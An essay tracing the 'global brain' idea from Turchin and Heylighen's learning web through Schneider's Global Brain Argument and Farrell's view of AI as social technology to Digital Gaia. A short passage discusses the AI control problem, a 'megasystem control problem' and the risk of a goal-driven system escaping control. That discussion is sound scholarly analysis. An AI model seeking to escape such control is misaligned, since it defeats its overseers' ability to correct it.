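In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), titled in tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, the Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin introduced the metasystem transition to account for how separate beings become one. In this transition, a new level of control emerges and integrates formerly separate systems. web3.lu's *Metasystem Transition* lists his sequence for animals as motion (the control of position), irritability, reflex, association, thought and culture (the control of thought). Each level controls the one below. For example, a reflex ties a response to a stimulus, and association lets an animal learn which stimulus should trigger the response.

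The change from single cells to many-celled organisms is the clearest case of separate living things combining. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) describes how it happens. Cells that used to separate after dividing stay together, at first all doing much the same work, and later specialise. Germ cells carry genes to the next generation, while other cells, such as liver and nerve cells, die with the body. Neighbouring cells stimulate or inhibit one another, with no central cell in control. The cells share the same genes, so they have little to gain from competing, and natural selection acts on the whole organism through its germ cells.

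Staying together was much easier for cells than specialising. The biologist Leo Buss counted 23 groups of protists, which are mostly single-celled organisms, and found that 17 had many-celled members. Only three groups, the plants, the fungi and the animals, had developed specialised cells in more than a handful of species.

Turchin expected people to make a similar transition. He predicted that their nervous systems would exchange information directly and that physical integration would probably create new forms of consciousness above the individual. Heylighen and Campbell object that in transitions such as the rise of learning or thought, the parts were neurons and muscles that already depended on one body, whereas people are separate, similar to one another and in competition for the same resources. Most of Turchin's sequence is therefore of little help in understanding society, and the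 useful precedents are the rare cases in which rivals merged.

William Powers, who developed a theory of control in living things, denied that societies have a higher level of control. In his view, a control system needs a goal, a way to sense the current state, a way to compare the two, and a means to act on the difference. He found these in individuals but not in any collective. In response, Heylighen and Campbell define social control more loosely, as anything that makes people act more for the group's benefit than they otherwise would. This definition covers laws and markets, but it is so broad that the presence of control no longer suggests a single mind.

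### The Brussels programme

Turchin founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn, who joined him in 1989, and Heylighen, who joined in 1990. Its members used the Internet to build a shared body of work on evolution and control. In that work, Joslyn, Turchin and Heylighen (1995) described language as a common extension of the brains of all members of society, and therefore a collective model of reality that everyone works to improve.

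In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which Turchin, de Rosnay, Stock, Russell and Mayer-Kress joined. The group held its first workshop in July 2001. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen also designed algorithms meant to let the Web learn from its users, which gave the programme something to build and test. Later a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation allowed CLEA, a research centre in Brussels, to create a Global Brain Institute. In 2015 CLEA organised a conference on the subject in Vienna.

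### Does the comparison excuse subordination?

When the plebeians of Rome rebelled, the consul Menenius Agrippa told them that the hands should not rise against the other organs, because the whole body would die. Marxists object that comparing society to a body makes the existing order look natural and hides conflicts between classes. Defenders of laissez-faire economics fear that treating people as cells gives a dictator an excuse to subordinate them.

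Spencer had an answer, since he held that a society's claims count only as far as they embody the claims of its members. The historian James Elwick traces this view to the animals Spencer had in mind. In the 1840s and 1850s, naturalists saw many invertebrates as compound creatures whose parts each had a simple "brain" and considerable independence. Spencer saw an organism as something like a political assembly in which every part acted in its own interest. Heylighen gives a similar answer, drawing on recent biology that describes organisms as decentralised and adaptive. He argues that a more organic society would have more freedom and diversity.

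These replies show that the comparison need not favour obedience. They also show that it cannot settle how much freedom people should have, since both a Roman consul and a Victorian liberal could use it.

### The free-rider objection

Evolutionary biology raises a harder problem, free riding, which means taking the benefits of cooperation without sharing the cost. Suppose ten people can each put 10 coins into a common pot, and someone doubles the pot and shares it equally. If all ten pay, each gets back 20 and gains 10. If one keeps his coins, everyone gets 18, so he gains 18 and the other nine gain 8. Everyone does better when all pay than when nobody does, yet each person does better still by not paying. Over time selection favours free riders, and the cooperation they depend on collapses.

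Ants largely escape this because workers are sterile and can pass on their genes only by helping the queen, whereas humans all compete to reproduce. Selection between groups might solve the problem for humans, as an invented example shows. In it, each person leaves one descendant plus twice the fraction of cooperators in the group, but cooperators leave 0.2 fewer.

| | Cooperators at first | Cooperators one generation later |
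|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (79%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Cooperators can lose ground within each group but still gain overall, because the more cooperative groups grow faster. If nothing else changes, free riders eventually take over those groups too. *Multilevel Selection Theory and Major Evolutionary Transitions* (2007) holds that a group becomes a higher-level organism when selection between groups outweighs selection within them, and that human evolution was probably such a transition.

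Heylighen and Campbell's answer is that pressure to conform can stop this. They draw on Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who modelled people's tendency to adopt whatever most of those around them believe. In the simplest version of that model, if a share *p* of a group holds a belief, the share after one round of learning is

*p*′ = *p* + *D* · *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The last bracket is positive above one half and negative below it, so majorities grow and minorities shrink. With *D* at 0.5, a share of 80 per cent rises to about 85, and a share of 20 per cent falls to about 15. Members become more alike and groups become more different, so selection has less to work on within groups and more to work on between them. A lone free rider faces the whole group's disapproval, and groups whose shared rules promote cooperation replace the others.

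The formula does not include the quality of the belief. Campbell, in *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders*, accepts that conformity makes groups uniform in useless beliefs as well as useful ones, so all improvement must come from competition between groups. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Heylighen's promise of diversity. He and Campbell reply that people who share rules of conduct can still differ in everything else, and that shared rules make it safe to specialise. That is plausible for trades and skills, but less so for moral and political views.

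Competition between groups tends to produce what Heylighen and Campbell call clique selfishness, which is loyalty inside the group and hostility to outsiders. It also cannot operate on humanity as a whole, because humanity has no rival group. Heylighen and Campbell saw no level of selection above the nation and therefore doubted Turchin's forecast of a world government. The evolutionary theorist John Stewart suggests another remedy, in which a warlord who seized a community to exploit it learns to protect it from theft and violence, because otherwise rival warlords will push him aside. This remedy also depends on rivals, which a ruler of the whole world would not have.

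### The test of online life

In 1995 Heylighen and Campbell hoped that the Web might let beneficial beliefs spread worldwide with little distortion and start a global pattern of cooperation, though they expected selfishness to cause major conflicts on the way. Heylighen later added that online knowledge is unusually safe from free riders. Someone who reads an article without contributing leaves just as much for the next reader, and contributors often gain reputation and useful feedback. This argument works well for information but fails for readers' attention, which is limited and which spam and fraud use up.

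Conformity clearly works within online groups. Votes push unpopular comments out of sight, moderators ban people who break the rules, and newcomers soon learn what a forum approves of. But this depends on people knowing who belongs to the group and what most members believe. A banned user can return under another name, and one person with many false accounts can pass for a majority. The Web has also made it easy to find a group that already agrees with you, so conformity within each group can drive groups apart. Wherever people can choose their company, conformity would produce clique selfishness more than global cooperation.

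Selection does act on online groups, but it rewards holding attention rather than cooperating. Platforms that depend on advertising need attention to survive, and a quarrelsome platform may hold it better than a cooperative one. Platform owners are also at the centre of a communication network, a position that Heylighen and Campbell thought especially open to abuse. Heylighen and Campbell cite experiments in which groups of five, each member holding a few playing cards, had to pick out the best poker hand. Groups that sent every message through one central person did better than groups in which everyone could talk to everyone, even when the least able member was in the centre. The person at the centre can therefore take a large share of the gains and still leave the group better off.

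## How a global brain was supposed to learn and think

The Web of the mid-1990s stored a lot of information but did not learn from its readers. Each page's author chose its links, which stayed the same even if most people ignored them. Heylighen and Bollen wanted the Web to reorganise itself as people used it. Their model was Hebbian learning, the principle that connections between nerve cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

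### The learning web

In place of nerve cells and their activity, Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, used pages and visits. Every possible link from one page to another has a weight, and each page displays its strongest links. Three rules change the weights as a reader moves about:

- Frequency: when a reader goes from A to B, the link A → B gains 1.
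- Transitivity: when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link A → C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: when a reader goes from A to B, the reverse link B → A gains 0.3.

The values 0.5 and 0.3 were largely arbitrary. Heylighen explained in *Collective Intelligence and its Implementation on the Web* that they should be below 1 because a reader's actual choice is better evidence than a guess based on it. Higher values would create more new links, but also more irrelevant ones.

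Suppose a site has pages on bread, yeast and beer, and its author has linked bread to yeast and yeast to beer. All link weights start at zero, and a page displays a new link once the link's weight reaches 1.5. After three readers go from bread to yeast to beer, the bread page displays a direct link to beer, and the next two readers take it.

| Link | After three readers | After five readers |
|---|---|---|
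| Bread → yeast | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Yeast → beer | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bread → beer | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Yeast → bread | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Beer → yeast | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Beer → bread | 0 | 0.6 |

The shortcut from bread to beer, which no author created, now outranks the link from bread to yeast. If many readers go on from beer to hops, a link from bread to hops will also start to gain weight, so a long chain can shrink to a single step.

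Bollen and Heylighen tested the rules on a network of the 150 most frequent English nouns that started with small random weights. They ran the experiment twice, for a few weeks each time, and Joslyn and colleagues date both runs to 1995. Visitors saw a word above a list of ten others and clicked the one they associated with it most strongly, which took them to that word's list. Each run attracted more than 600 people, who made about ten choices each. The first run left out the symmetry rule.

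The lists soon made sense. The word "mind" began with random links to "table", "order" and "figure", but after 4,200 choices across the network, its top three links were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". By the end of the second run, the words had formed nine clusters, including one of "building", "office", "work" and "room". At least six of the 20 strongest links had gained weight through transitivity or symmetry before visitors began to choose them directly.

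The process could go wrong in two ways. First, visitors mostly chose from the first ten words they saw, so a link that reached the list by luck might have stayed there. This seems to have done little harm, since the clusters from the two runs, which had different random starts, overlapped by 76 per cent, though Bollen and Heylighen did not consider two runs conclusive. Second, words with many incoming links drew most of the traffic, so other words had few visitors and stayed poorly connected. The symmetry rule reduced this effect by creating links that led back out of the heavily linked group.

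In a follow-up, *Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, Bollen and Heylighen used a program to simulate a visitor with a fixed map of associations. The program trained 20 networks separately, for 3,000 steps each. The networks' weights correlated with one another at 0.79 on average and with the program's map at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The rules can therefore recover a set of associations from a record of choices alone.

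However, the network recovered only what every English speaker already knew. The experiment showed that a crowd can fill a shared memory without coordination, but it did not show that the memory then holds more than any one contributor could have supplied alone. Bollen and Heylighen expected real pages to do better, because the readers of a specialised page are specialists who together know of relevant material that its author has missed. This is plausible, but an experiment with single words could not test it. People looking for information also behave differently from volunteers playing an association game.

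### From memory to thought

A brain also has to use what it remembers. Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, proposed that the Web could think by spreading activation, a process in which an active concept partly activates the concepts it links to. The activation of page *j* is the sum of what reaches it:

*aⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢⱼ* · *aᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is the activation of a page *i* that links to it and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of that link.

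In one example, a dog keeps licking the mirror and its owner searches for information about it. No document contains the words "dog", "licking" and "mirror", but one discusses animals that like to touch glass. Suppose each search word starts with an activation of 1 and every link passes on half of the activation it receives. "Dog" activates "animal", "licking" activates "touching" and "mirror" activates "glass", each at 0.5. The document on animals touching glass receives 0.25 from each of these three words, for a total of 0.75, while a document on the glass trade receives only 0.25. The search so finds the right document even though it shares no words with the question. Small programs called software agents would carry the activation from site to site, splitting into copies where the links branched.

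Heylighen and Bollen called the next stage metarationality, the ability to form new concepts and rules. If most people recorded as licking mirrors had a certain nervous disease, the Web might infer that licking mirrors is a symptom, even if nobody had written that down. It would also look for gaps and contradictions in its own knowledge and ask the people most likely to resolve them. Users' brains would then be nodes in the Web, and a train of thought could run from one person through the network to another. To keep people contributing, the system might answer only those who provided some knowledge in return. Heylighen and Bollen had no way to merge people's conflicting goals, and said that huge obstacles remained.

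They thought their design avoided the main obstacle that had held back AI. Programmers would not have to write down a mass of common-sense facts, because millions of users would supply them. They were largely right about the source, since language models acquired much of their common sense from text people put online. A chatbot can now discuss the dog and the mirror. But developers extracted that knowledge by training neural networks to predict text, not by following readers from page to page.

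### What search engines and platforms built

The learning web would have required changes to the Web's protocols. Servers would have had to share which page a reader had visited two steps earlier, and to store links separately from documents. The Web never adopted these changes, and companies instead collected records of readers' visits on their own servers, which required no one else's agreement.

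Google's original ranking method, PageRank, rates a page highly if many highly rated pages link to it. Heylighen objected that it was static, since it used the links that authors had already made and ignored what readers did with them. Amazon's lists of books that the same customers had bought were closer to his idea. He proposed a general formula for such lists, in which the strength of the link from item *y* to item *x* is the share of people choosing *y* who also chose *x*:

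*M*(*y* → *x*) = number who chose both / number who chose *y*

If 200 people buy a book on beekeeping and 50 of them also buy a popular novel, the link from beekeeping to the novel has a strength of 0.25. If 5,000 people buy the novel, the link in the other direction is only 0.01, so the novel's page does not fill up with obscure suggestions.

Recommendation systems resemble the learning web in turning each person's choices into guidance for others and in tending to reinforce whatever they already display. They differ chiefly in purpose. Heylighen and Bollen wanted to shorten the path to what a reader was looking for, whereas a platform that lives on advertising earns more when people stay. Both purposes can use time spent on a page as a measure. Bollen and Heylighen suggested rewarding a link only if the reader then spent long enough on the page, to keep poor pages from gaining weight. But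 readers may stay because a page is useful or only because it is hard to leave, and advertisers pay in both cases.

Most platforms also show each user a different selection. The learning web had one map for everyone, so a specialist's choices could improve what a beginner saw. Personal recommendations still draw on other people's behaviour, but mainly that of people with similar tastes, so they are better at helping someone find a film than at giving a society a shared understanding of a subject.

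### Stigmergy

Readers of the learning web help one another without meeting. One reader's path changes a weight, which changes what the next reader sees. This is a form of stigmergy, coordination through traces that are left in a shared medium and prompt others to do further work. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how insects build together. According to *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016), the traces lead the insects to do tasks in the right order without planning, control or direct contact.

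Termites first drop mud more or less at random, but they prefer to add to existing heaps, especially large ones, so small heaps stop growing and large ones become columns. The columns lean towards each other and join in arches because termites favour the places with the most mud nearby. Ants returning from food leave a scent that other ants follow and strengthen, and the scent evaporates when the food runs out. The learning web can imitate this evaporation by scaling down all the weights after each visit, so that unused links fade.

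Among people, the standard example is Wikipedia. One reader adds a missing date to an article, another corrects it, and a third adds a reference. A spoken message is lost if the listener is absent or misunderstands it, but an edit stays on the page for anyone who can improve it. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* uses a joke to show what happens when people follow a plan regardless of the state of the work. One park worker digs holes and another fills them in, even though the man who plants the trees has not turned up. Workers who responded to the state of the ground would have stopped at the first empty hole.

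Stigmergy by itself works only when people's goals are compatible. A reader raised the problem of conflicting goals in a comment on Heylighen's essay. If two editors want an article to say opposite things, each one's edit prompts the other to undo it. Heylighen counts it as a strength that nobody needs to know who left a trace or why, but this also makes traces easy to forge. For example, website owners built networks of worthless pages that linked to their own sites, just to raise their search rankings.

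### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

In Heylighen and Bollen's design, people supply nearly all the knowledge and the network connects it. More recent versions give AI a larger part. Undark (2026) reviewed *The God Test*, in which the writer Robert Wright updates Teilhard's noosphere by adding AIs to the people who serve as its neurons. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, has set out the idea as an explicit argument. Its premises, as Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives them, are roughly:

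1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is hyperintelligent.
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, meaning an integrated, adaptive system of worldwide reach that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become two-way nodes in that system.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

It follows that people who connect themselves in this way become part of a global brain.

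Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" to mean either superintelligent or "savant". A savant system can handle many subjects and far surpasses people in some respects, but also has serious defects that normal adults lack. Chatbots could write a ten-page paper in seconds, yet they invented facts and flattered their users. Schneider, who finished the paper in January 2025, therefore considered the first premise already true. But it is true partly because a savant system need not outdo the most capable people at nearly everything, so its truth does not establish that superhuman intelligence exists.

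She also thinks the third premise is already true. A camera that films a beach is a one-way node, because it sends information and receives none. Someone who uses social media is a two-way node, or "d-node". The platform's algorithm learns from what the person watches and changes what it shows next, which affects what the person believes and does. Brain implants would strengthen this feedback, but a phone is enough to create it.

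Schneider is unsure about the second premise. Some of the relevant systems may be secret, such as those that governments might build on top of commercial data. If the premise isn't already true, she expects it to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

Feedback alone does not make one thing part of another, so the fourth premise is less secure than it looks. Two tennis players respond to each other's every stroke, but neither is part of the other. Whether a user is part of a global brain or merely deals with several companies depends on whether there is one larger system to belong to. The argument therefore depends on the second premise.

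### From many services to one system

Schneider's main example of growing unity is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its search, email, maps and document services share data and AI models, adjust to one another in real time and serve goals that the company sets centrally. She expects such integration to increase because firms want it for profit and governments want it for security.

She defines a global brain as a complex adaptive system that contains nodes, draws on a large part of the Internet's content and has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory and prediction. The interacting parts of a complex adaptive system adapt and produce behaviour that is hard to foresee from the rules they follow. A global brain must also either pursue its own goals, which makes it "autonomous" in her terms, or be controlled by an organisation, which makes it "leashed in".

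Allowing for the leashed-in kind makes the second premise much easier to satisfy. Alphabet's services arguably come close already. But the company's management unites them, so this global brain would be a large firm with very good software. That is compatible with List and Pettit's account of group agents and requires no new mind on the network.

An autonomous global brain would be something new, but integration is weak evidence for one. Schneider counts economies as complex adaptive systems too, and they can adapt without an overall goal. Sharing data makes services more useful to each other without giving them a common purpose. Competition also works against a single system because, as Schneider points out, big technology companies make it inconvenient to combine their services with a rival's. Her argument allows for several global brains, but the more there are, the less each resembles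 the single network of all people and computers that Heylighen had in mind.

William Powers's criteria for a control system suggest a better test. A platform's recommendation system has a target, such as viewing time. It measures its performance, compares the result with the target and changes what people see. The Internet as a whole does none of this. To show that a collection of services had become one agent, someone would have to disturb one service and find that the others compensated to protect a common goal, as a body shivers to keep its temperature up. Schneider mentions integrated information theory as a possible measure of how closely services are connected, but does not apply it.

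Schneider describes a difficulty that any such test would face, the "network identification problem". One app may serve several networks at once, and some of their members may be hidden, so even specialists cannot tell where a network begins and ends. She presents this as a danger to users, who cannot know what is influencing them. It is also a problem for her own argument, because if nobody can find the edges of a system, it is hard to show that it is one system rather than several overlapping ones.

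Schneider's warning about control does not depend on the answer. She and her co-author Kyle Kilian describe a "megasystem control problem", which arises when AI services from competing organisations interact, whereas the usual control problem concerns one AI system that outthinks its makers. Each company can test and correct its own model, but no company or government has authority over the combination. Schneider likens testing models individually to studying one bird to explain the movements of a flock.

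Her evidence that such combinations could become dangerous is weak. She cites OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, in which teams of AI players learned to hoard objects to gain an advantage. One company designed that game and rewarded the players for winning, so it is a poor guide to how independent services would behave on the open Internet. Financial markets offer a closer precedent. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while many firms' automated trading programs reacted to one another. The market did damage without having a mind of its own, though nobody intended it and no single firm could have prevented it.

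### Technologies rather than minds

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think it is wrong to describe large AI models as emerging minds. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how content passes from mind to mind. A social technology coordinates people on a large scale.

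The argument starts from summaries that leave things out. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, so a baker can respond to a poor harvest without knowing that it happened. Election results and economic statistics condense other kinds of information. A language model condenses a vast body of text and can also rearrange it on request. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is therefore drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view, people mistake the model for an agent, much as they speak of what "the market" wants.

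Farrell and colleagues argue that agents can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals. They say large models cannot do these things because they "simply sample and generate text and images", and that greater scale will not change this. That description is now outdated, because developers also train models by trial and error to complete tasks, and run them as agents that plan, act and check the results over many steps.

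The comparison with institutions does not depend on that claim, however. A bureaucracy is a social technology even though its staff are all agents, and a network of AI agents and people could be one too. Farrell and Shalizi develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They name Vinge as a source of the myth of self-interested superintelligence, and date the real Singularity to the Industrial Revolution, when markets, bureaucracies and democracy let people solve problems together on an unprecedented scale. They see nothing in these systems that could reasonably be called intentionality. List would disagree about well-organised bureaucracies. But if only capacity matters, as in Vinge's network scenario, a social technology could be enough even without intentions.

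The same essay points out that companies can update the models behind social media feeds often and cheaply, whereas the largest language models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at long intervals. The learning web changed with every click, and recommendation systems adapt almost as quickly. Language models have far more knowledge but acquire it in batches.

The two views also call for different precautions. If Schneider is right, the main task is to keep a system with its own goals from escaping control. Farrell and colleagues are more concerned with who owns the technology and who gains from it. They note that print eventually acquired editors and libel laws, and markets acquired deposit insurance and regulators, but only because people worked to establish them. They also expect a conflict between those who produce information and those who distribute it, since each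 side depends on the other but wants to pay it as little as possible. In 1996 Heylighen and Bollen imagined that users would contribute knowledge in exchange for access. A language model can learn from what people have published without their getting anything in return, and someone who gets an answer from a chatbot may never visit the page it came from. This weakens the incentive to publish new material, which a global brain of either kind would need.

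## Digital Gaia: intelligence in networks of embedded processors

Embedded processors are the small computers inside cars, lifts, thermostats and electricity meters. In the 2008 definitions that Gizmodo quotes, Digital Gaia is the scenario in which the network of these processors becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. It doesn't need people as components, whereas the superhuman being in the Internet scenario includes humanity, and in most versions of the global brain people supply much of the knowledge and make many of the decisions. If people stopped taking part, a Digital Gaia would go on reading its sensors and running its machinery, at least until something needed repair, while the Internet scenario would lose most of its intelligence.

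### From a remark to a route

Vinge suggested in 1993 that when the singularity came, human artefacts might seem to wake as a whole. He thought it would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who might only have been adjusting a few parameters. The cause could still be an ordinary AI program whose effects spread through networks to everyday objects.

By April 2005, Vinge was treating networks of embedded processors as a separate possible route to superhuman intelligence. He told the USENIX computing conference that if such systems succeeded, "the physical world awakes" (Vinge, 2005). He proposed that reality should be its own database, with every object able to identify and locate itself and communicate with objects nearby. For example, a warehouse's stock list becomes wrong when someone moves a box without recording it, but if the boxes reported their own positions, the warehouse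 would not need a list. He also used this scenario to illustrate a soft takeoff, which might leave time to plan and to establish good relations with the new entities.

In a 2010 talk, Vinge called Digital Gaia "a clearcut, credible path to the Singularity". By then his idea included sensors and processors inside people's bodies as well as in their possessions. He joked that if the idea resembled a religion, it was animism rather than belief in an apocalypse. But he does not explain in his notes for the talk how so many small devices would come to think.

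He pointed instead to the novels of the Canadian writer Karl Schroeder. In *Ventus* (2001), tiny machines have made a planet habitable but no longer recognise the human settlers they were built to serve. In *The Sunless Countries*, dust motes evolve an aircraft on the spot when asked for one. The novels make the scenario easier to picture but are not evidence that anyone could build it.

### Why regulating a planet is not intelligence

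The name comes from the Gaia hypothesis, which the chemist James Lovelock developed with Lynn Margulis in the 1970s. It holds that living things keep the Earth habitable through negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that oppose it. Lovelock and Andrew Watson illustrated this in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model planet where only black and white daisies grow under a slowly brightening sun. At first the black daisies do better because they absorb heat, and they warm the planet. As the sun brightens, white daisies spread and reflect more of its light. This keeps the temperature fairly steady for a long time without any planning.

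Eventually the sun becomes too bright even for white daisies. They die, and the temperature jumps. The daisies can handle one kind of disturbance within a certain range, but they cannot find a new solution outside it. Intelligence requires some ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so billions of thermostats could regulate every building on Earth without being intelligent.

Biologists such as Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection could not have produced Gaia, because planets do not compete and reproduce as organisms do. This objection does not apply to Digital Gaia, since engineers can design feedback deliberately, although they would still have to design something that learns.

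### One loop through a power grid

A network of this kind needs sensors, processors, communication links and actuators, which are devices such as valves and motors that act on the world. It also needs a learning rule, a procedure for changing what it does in response to results. An electricity grid with smart meters can have all five. Suppose a utility has to cut demand by 30 megawatts on a winter evening and has its customers' permission to switch off their water heaters for half an hour:

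1. Smart meters measure each household's use and send readings every 15 minutes.
2. The utility's computer forecasts the peak. A heater draws 3 kilowatts but runs a third of the time, so the program expects to save 1 kilowatt per heater and selects 30,000 of them.
3. A radio signal opens a switch in each selected heater.
4. The next readings show that demand fell by only 24 megawatts, or 0.8 kilowatts per heater.
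5. The program updates its estimate and selects 37,500 heaters the next evening.

The loop learns, but almost all the computing happens at the utility, and people chose the goal. It can also cause a second peak in demand if all the heaters come back on together with cold tanks, so the utility has to stagger them. Such loops could spread widely. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, lists Canada, China, France and Saudi Arabia among the countries where every customer has a smart meter. However, many meters only measure electricity use and don't control anything.

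### How much computing the devices contain

IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025, 13 per cent more than a year earlier. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow* (2026) gives almost the same total and forecasts 48 billion by 2035. Almost 60 per cent are consumer products. Transforma expects the largest groups in 2035 to be inventory management, particularly electronic shelf labels in shops, and audio-visual equipment such as televisions and smart speakers. The close agreement between the two firms' totals is a little misleading, because estimates for devices on mobile networks alone differ widely. Transforma counts 2.4 billion, while Evertiq's *Cellulära IoT-intäkter nådde 14,5 miljarder euro under 2025* (2026) reports 4.2 billion, a count from the analyst firm Berg Insight.

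Fewer than 1 per cent of the devices have an AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Analysts measure the world's AI computing in Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips that each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million H100s in May 2026. The speeds of the smaller chips and the number of phones below are assumed round figures.

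| | Number | Operations per second, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices, ordinary processors | 21 billion | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Connected devices, AI accelerators | 0.2 billion at most | 10¹² | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Phones with AI accelerators | 1 billion | 10¹³ | 10²² |
| AI chips, mostly in data centres | 20 million | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²² |

On these figures, the ordinary processors in all 21 billion devices together match about 2,000 H100s, or a ten-thousandth of the world's AI chips. Even if they were a hundred times faster, they would match only 1 per cent. The gap may be larger, because Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 giant sites, including unfinished ones, amount to 12 million H100s and about 27 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of 44 million. The gap is also growing. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity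 is doubling every 7 months* that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Phones are the exception, since their accelerators together have something like half the computing power of the data centres, though at lower precision. But a phone running at full load soon gets hot and drains its battery, and its owner bought it for other purposes. Data-centre chips run all day and belong to a few owners. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

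### Device or data centre

Processing data on a device often uses less energy than sending it elsewhere. Suppose a battery-powered sensor that listens for breaking glass uses 0.1 nanojoules per operation and 100 nanojoules, a thousand times as much, per bit sent by radio. Streaming the sound at 256,000 bits a second would empty a coin-sized battery holding 2,400 joules in about 26 hours. If the sensor instead analysed the sound itself, using 10 million operations a second, and sent a message only when glass broke, the battery would last about four weeks.

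For harder problems, however, sending data takes less energy than processing it on the sensor. A large language model may need 10¹⁴ operations to write a page. The sensor's processor would take more than eleven days and use up four batteries, even if the model fitted in its memory. Sending a 100-word question to a data centre would use less than a thousandth of a joule.

Bandwidth limits how much the devices can send. If all 21 billion streamed sound at that rate, they would produce about 670 terabytes a second. Mobile networks carried 229 exabytes a month, or about 88 terabytes a second, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026). Most devices connect through home or office lines rather than mobile networks, but video would need far more capacity than sound.

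Delay matters most for machines that move, and little for something like a water heater. A message might take a tenth of a second to reach a data centre and return. A car on a motorway travels about three metres in that time, so its onboard computer has to determine when to brake. Because of these constraints, devices filter what they sense and react quickly, while data centres do the heavy reasoning.

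### What device networks have done

In the late 1990s Kristofer Pister, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed "smart dust", wireless sensors about a millimetre across. In a 2001 test in the California desert, a drone dropped six much larger prototypes beside a road. They synchronised their clocks, detected passing vehicles with magnetic sensors and sent the results to the drone. Batteries and antennas have proved much harder to shrink than processors, so most wireless sensors are still far bigger than Pister proposed.

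Later networks did useful scientific work. In 2005 researchers placed 16 sensors on Reventador, a volcano in Ecuador, for 19 days. When enough sensors detected a tremor at about the same time, a base station collected their full recordings. Google has used Android phones in a similar way since 2020. When a phone detects shaking, it sends a short message to a server, which compares messages from many phones to determine whether there is an earthquake and, if so, warns people further away. The network can identify earthquakes, which no single phone could do reliably. This is a gain in collective capacity, but the network does only this one task, using a method that engineers designed.

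Faults and attacks can also spread through such networks. Vinge warned in 2005 that uniform, ubiquitous chips could be a single point of failure, though he expected variety in software to prevent a total collapse. In 2016 a program called Mirai spread because many products shared the same factory passwords. Infected devices searched the Internet for more targets and tried about 60 common passwords on them. At its peak, Mirai had infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and other devices. That October, attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix.

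Another group of researchers showed in 2016 that one brand of smart light bulb could infect its neighbours directly by radio. They calculated that an infection could cross a city the size of Paris if about 15,000 of the bulbs were scattered across it, but would die out locally if there were far fewer. This network does behave differently once it has enough units, as Mayer-Kress expected of humanity, but the new behaviour is only the spread of a program and involves no gain in intelligence.

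### Planetary intelligence

Three scientists who study life in the universe have tried to say what intelligence would mean for a whole planet. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge at a planetary scale, integrated into how the planet's systems work. They list five properties that such a planet should have:

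- emergence, meaning large-scale behaviour that the parts alone do not show;
- networks that carry information;
- information that has meaning for the system, as a fall in sugar matters to a bacterium;
- parts that adapt to one another, with boundaries that respond to signals;
- autopoiesis, or self-maintenance, in which the system keeps producing the conditions for its own survival.

They think a planet with a mature biosphere may already have all five to some degree. Human technology has spread across the Earth, but it damages the conditions it depends on, so they call the present stage an "immature technosphere" and place it below a mature biosphere. They cite the agreement to stop destroying the ozone layer as an example of planetary intelligence beginning to appear.

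A simple model makes the lack of self-maintenance more precise. It compares the pace of population growth with the pace of climate change:

γ = (*S* · *P* · *N*) / (*B* · Δ*T*)

*S* is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, *P* is emissions per person, *N* is the largest population the planet can support, *B* is the natural birth rate and Δ*T* is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. Suppose a full population warms the planet by 0.05 degrees a year and can tolerate 3 degrees, so it reaches the limit in 60 years. With a birth rate of 1 per cent a year, the characteristic time for population growth is 100 years, so γ is 100/60, or about 1.7. When γ is above 1, the civilisation pushes the climate out of its safe range faster than the civilisation and climate can settle into balance, and in the model the population falls sharply.

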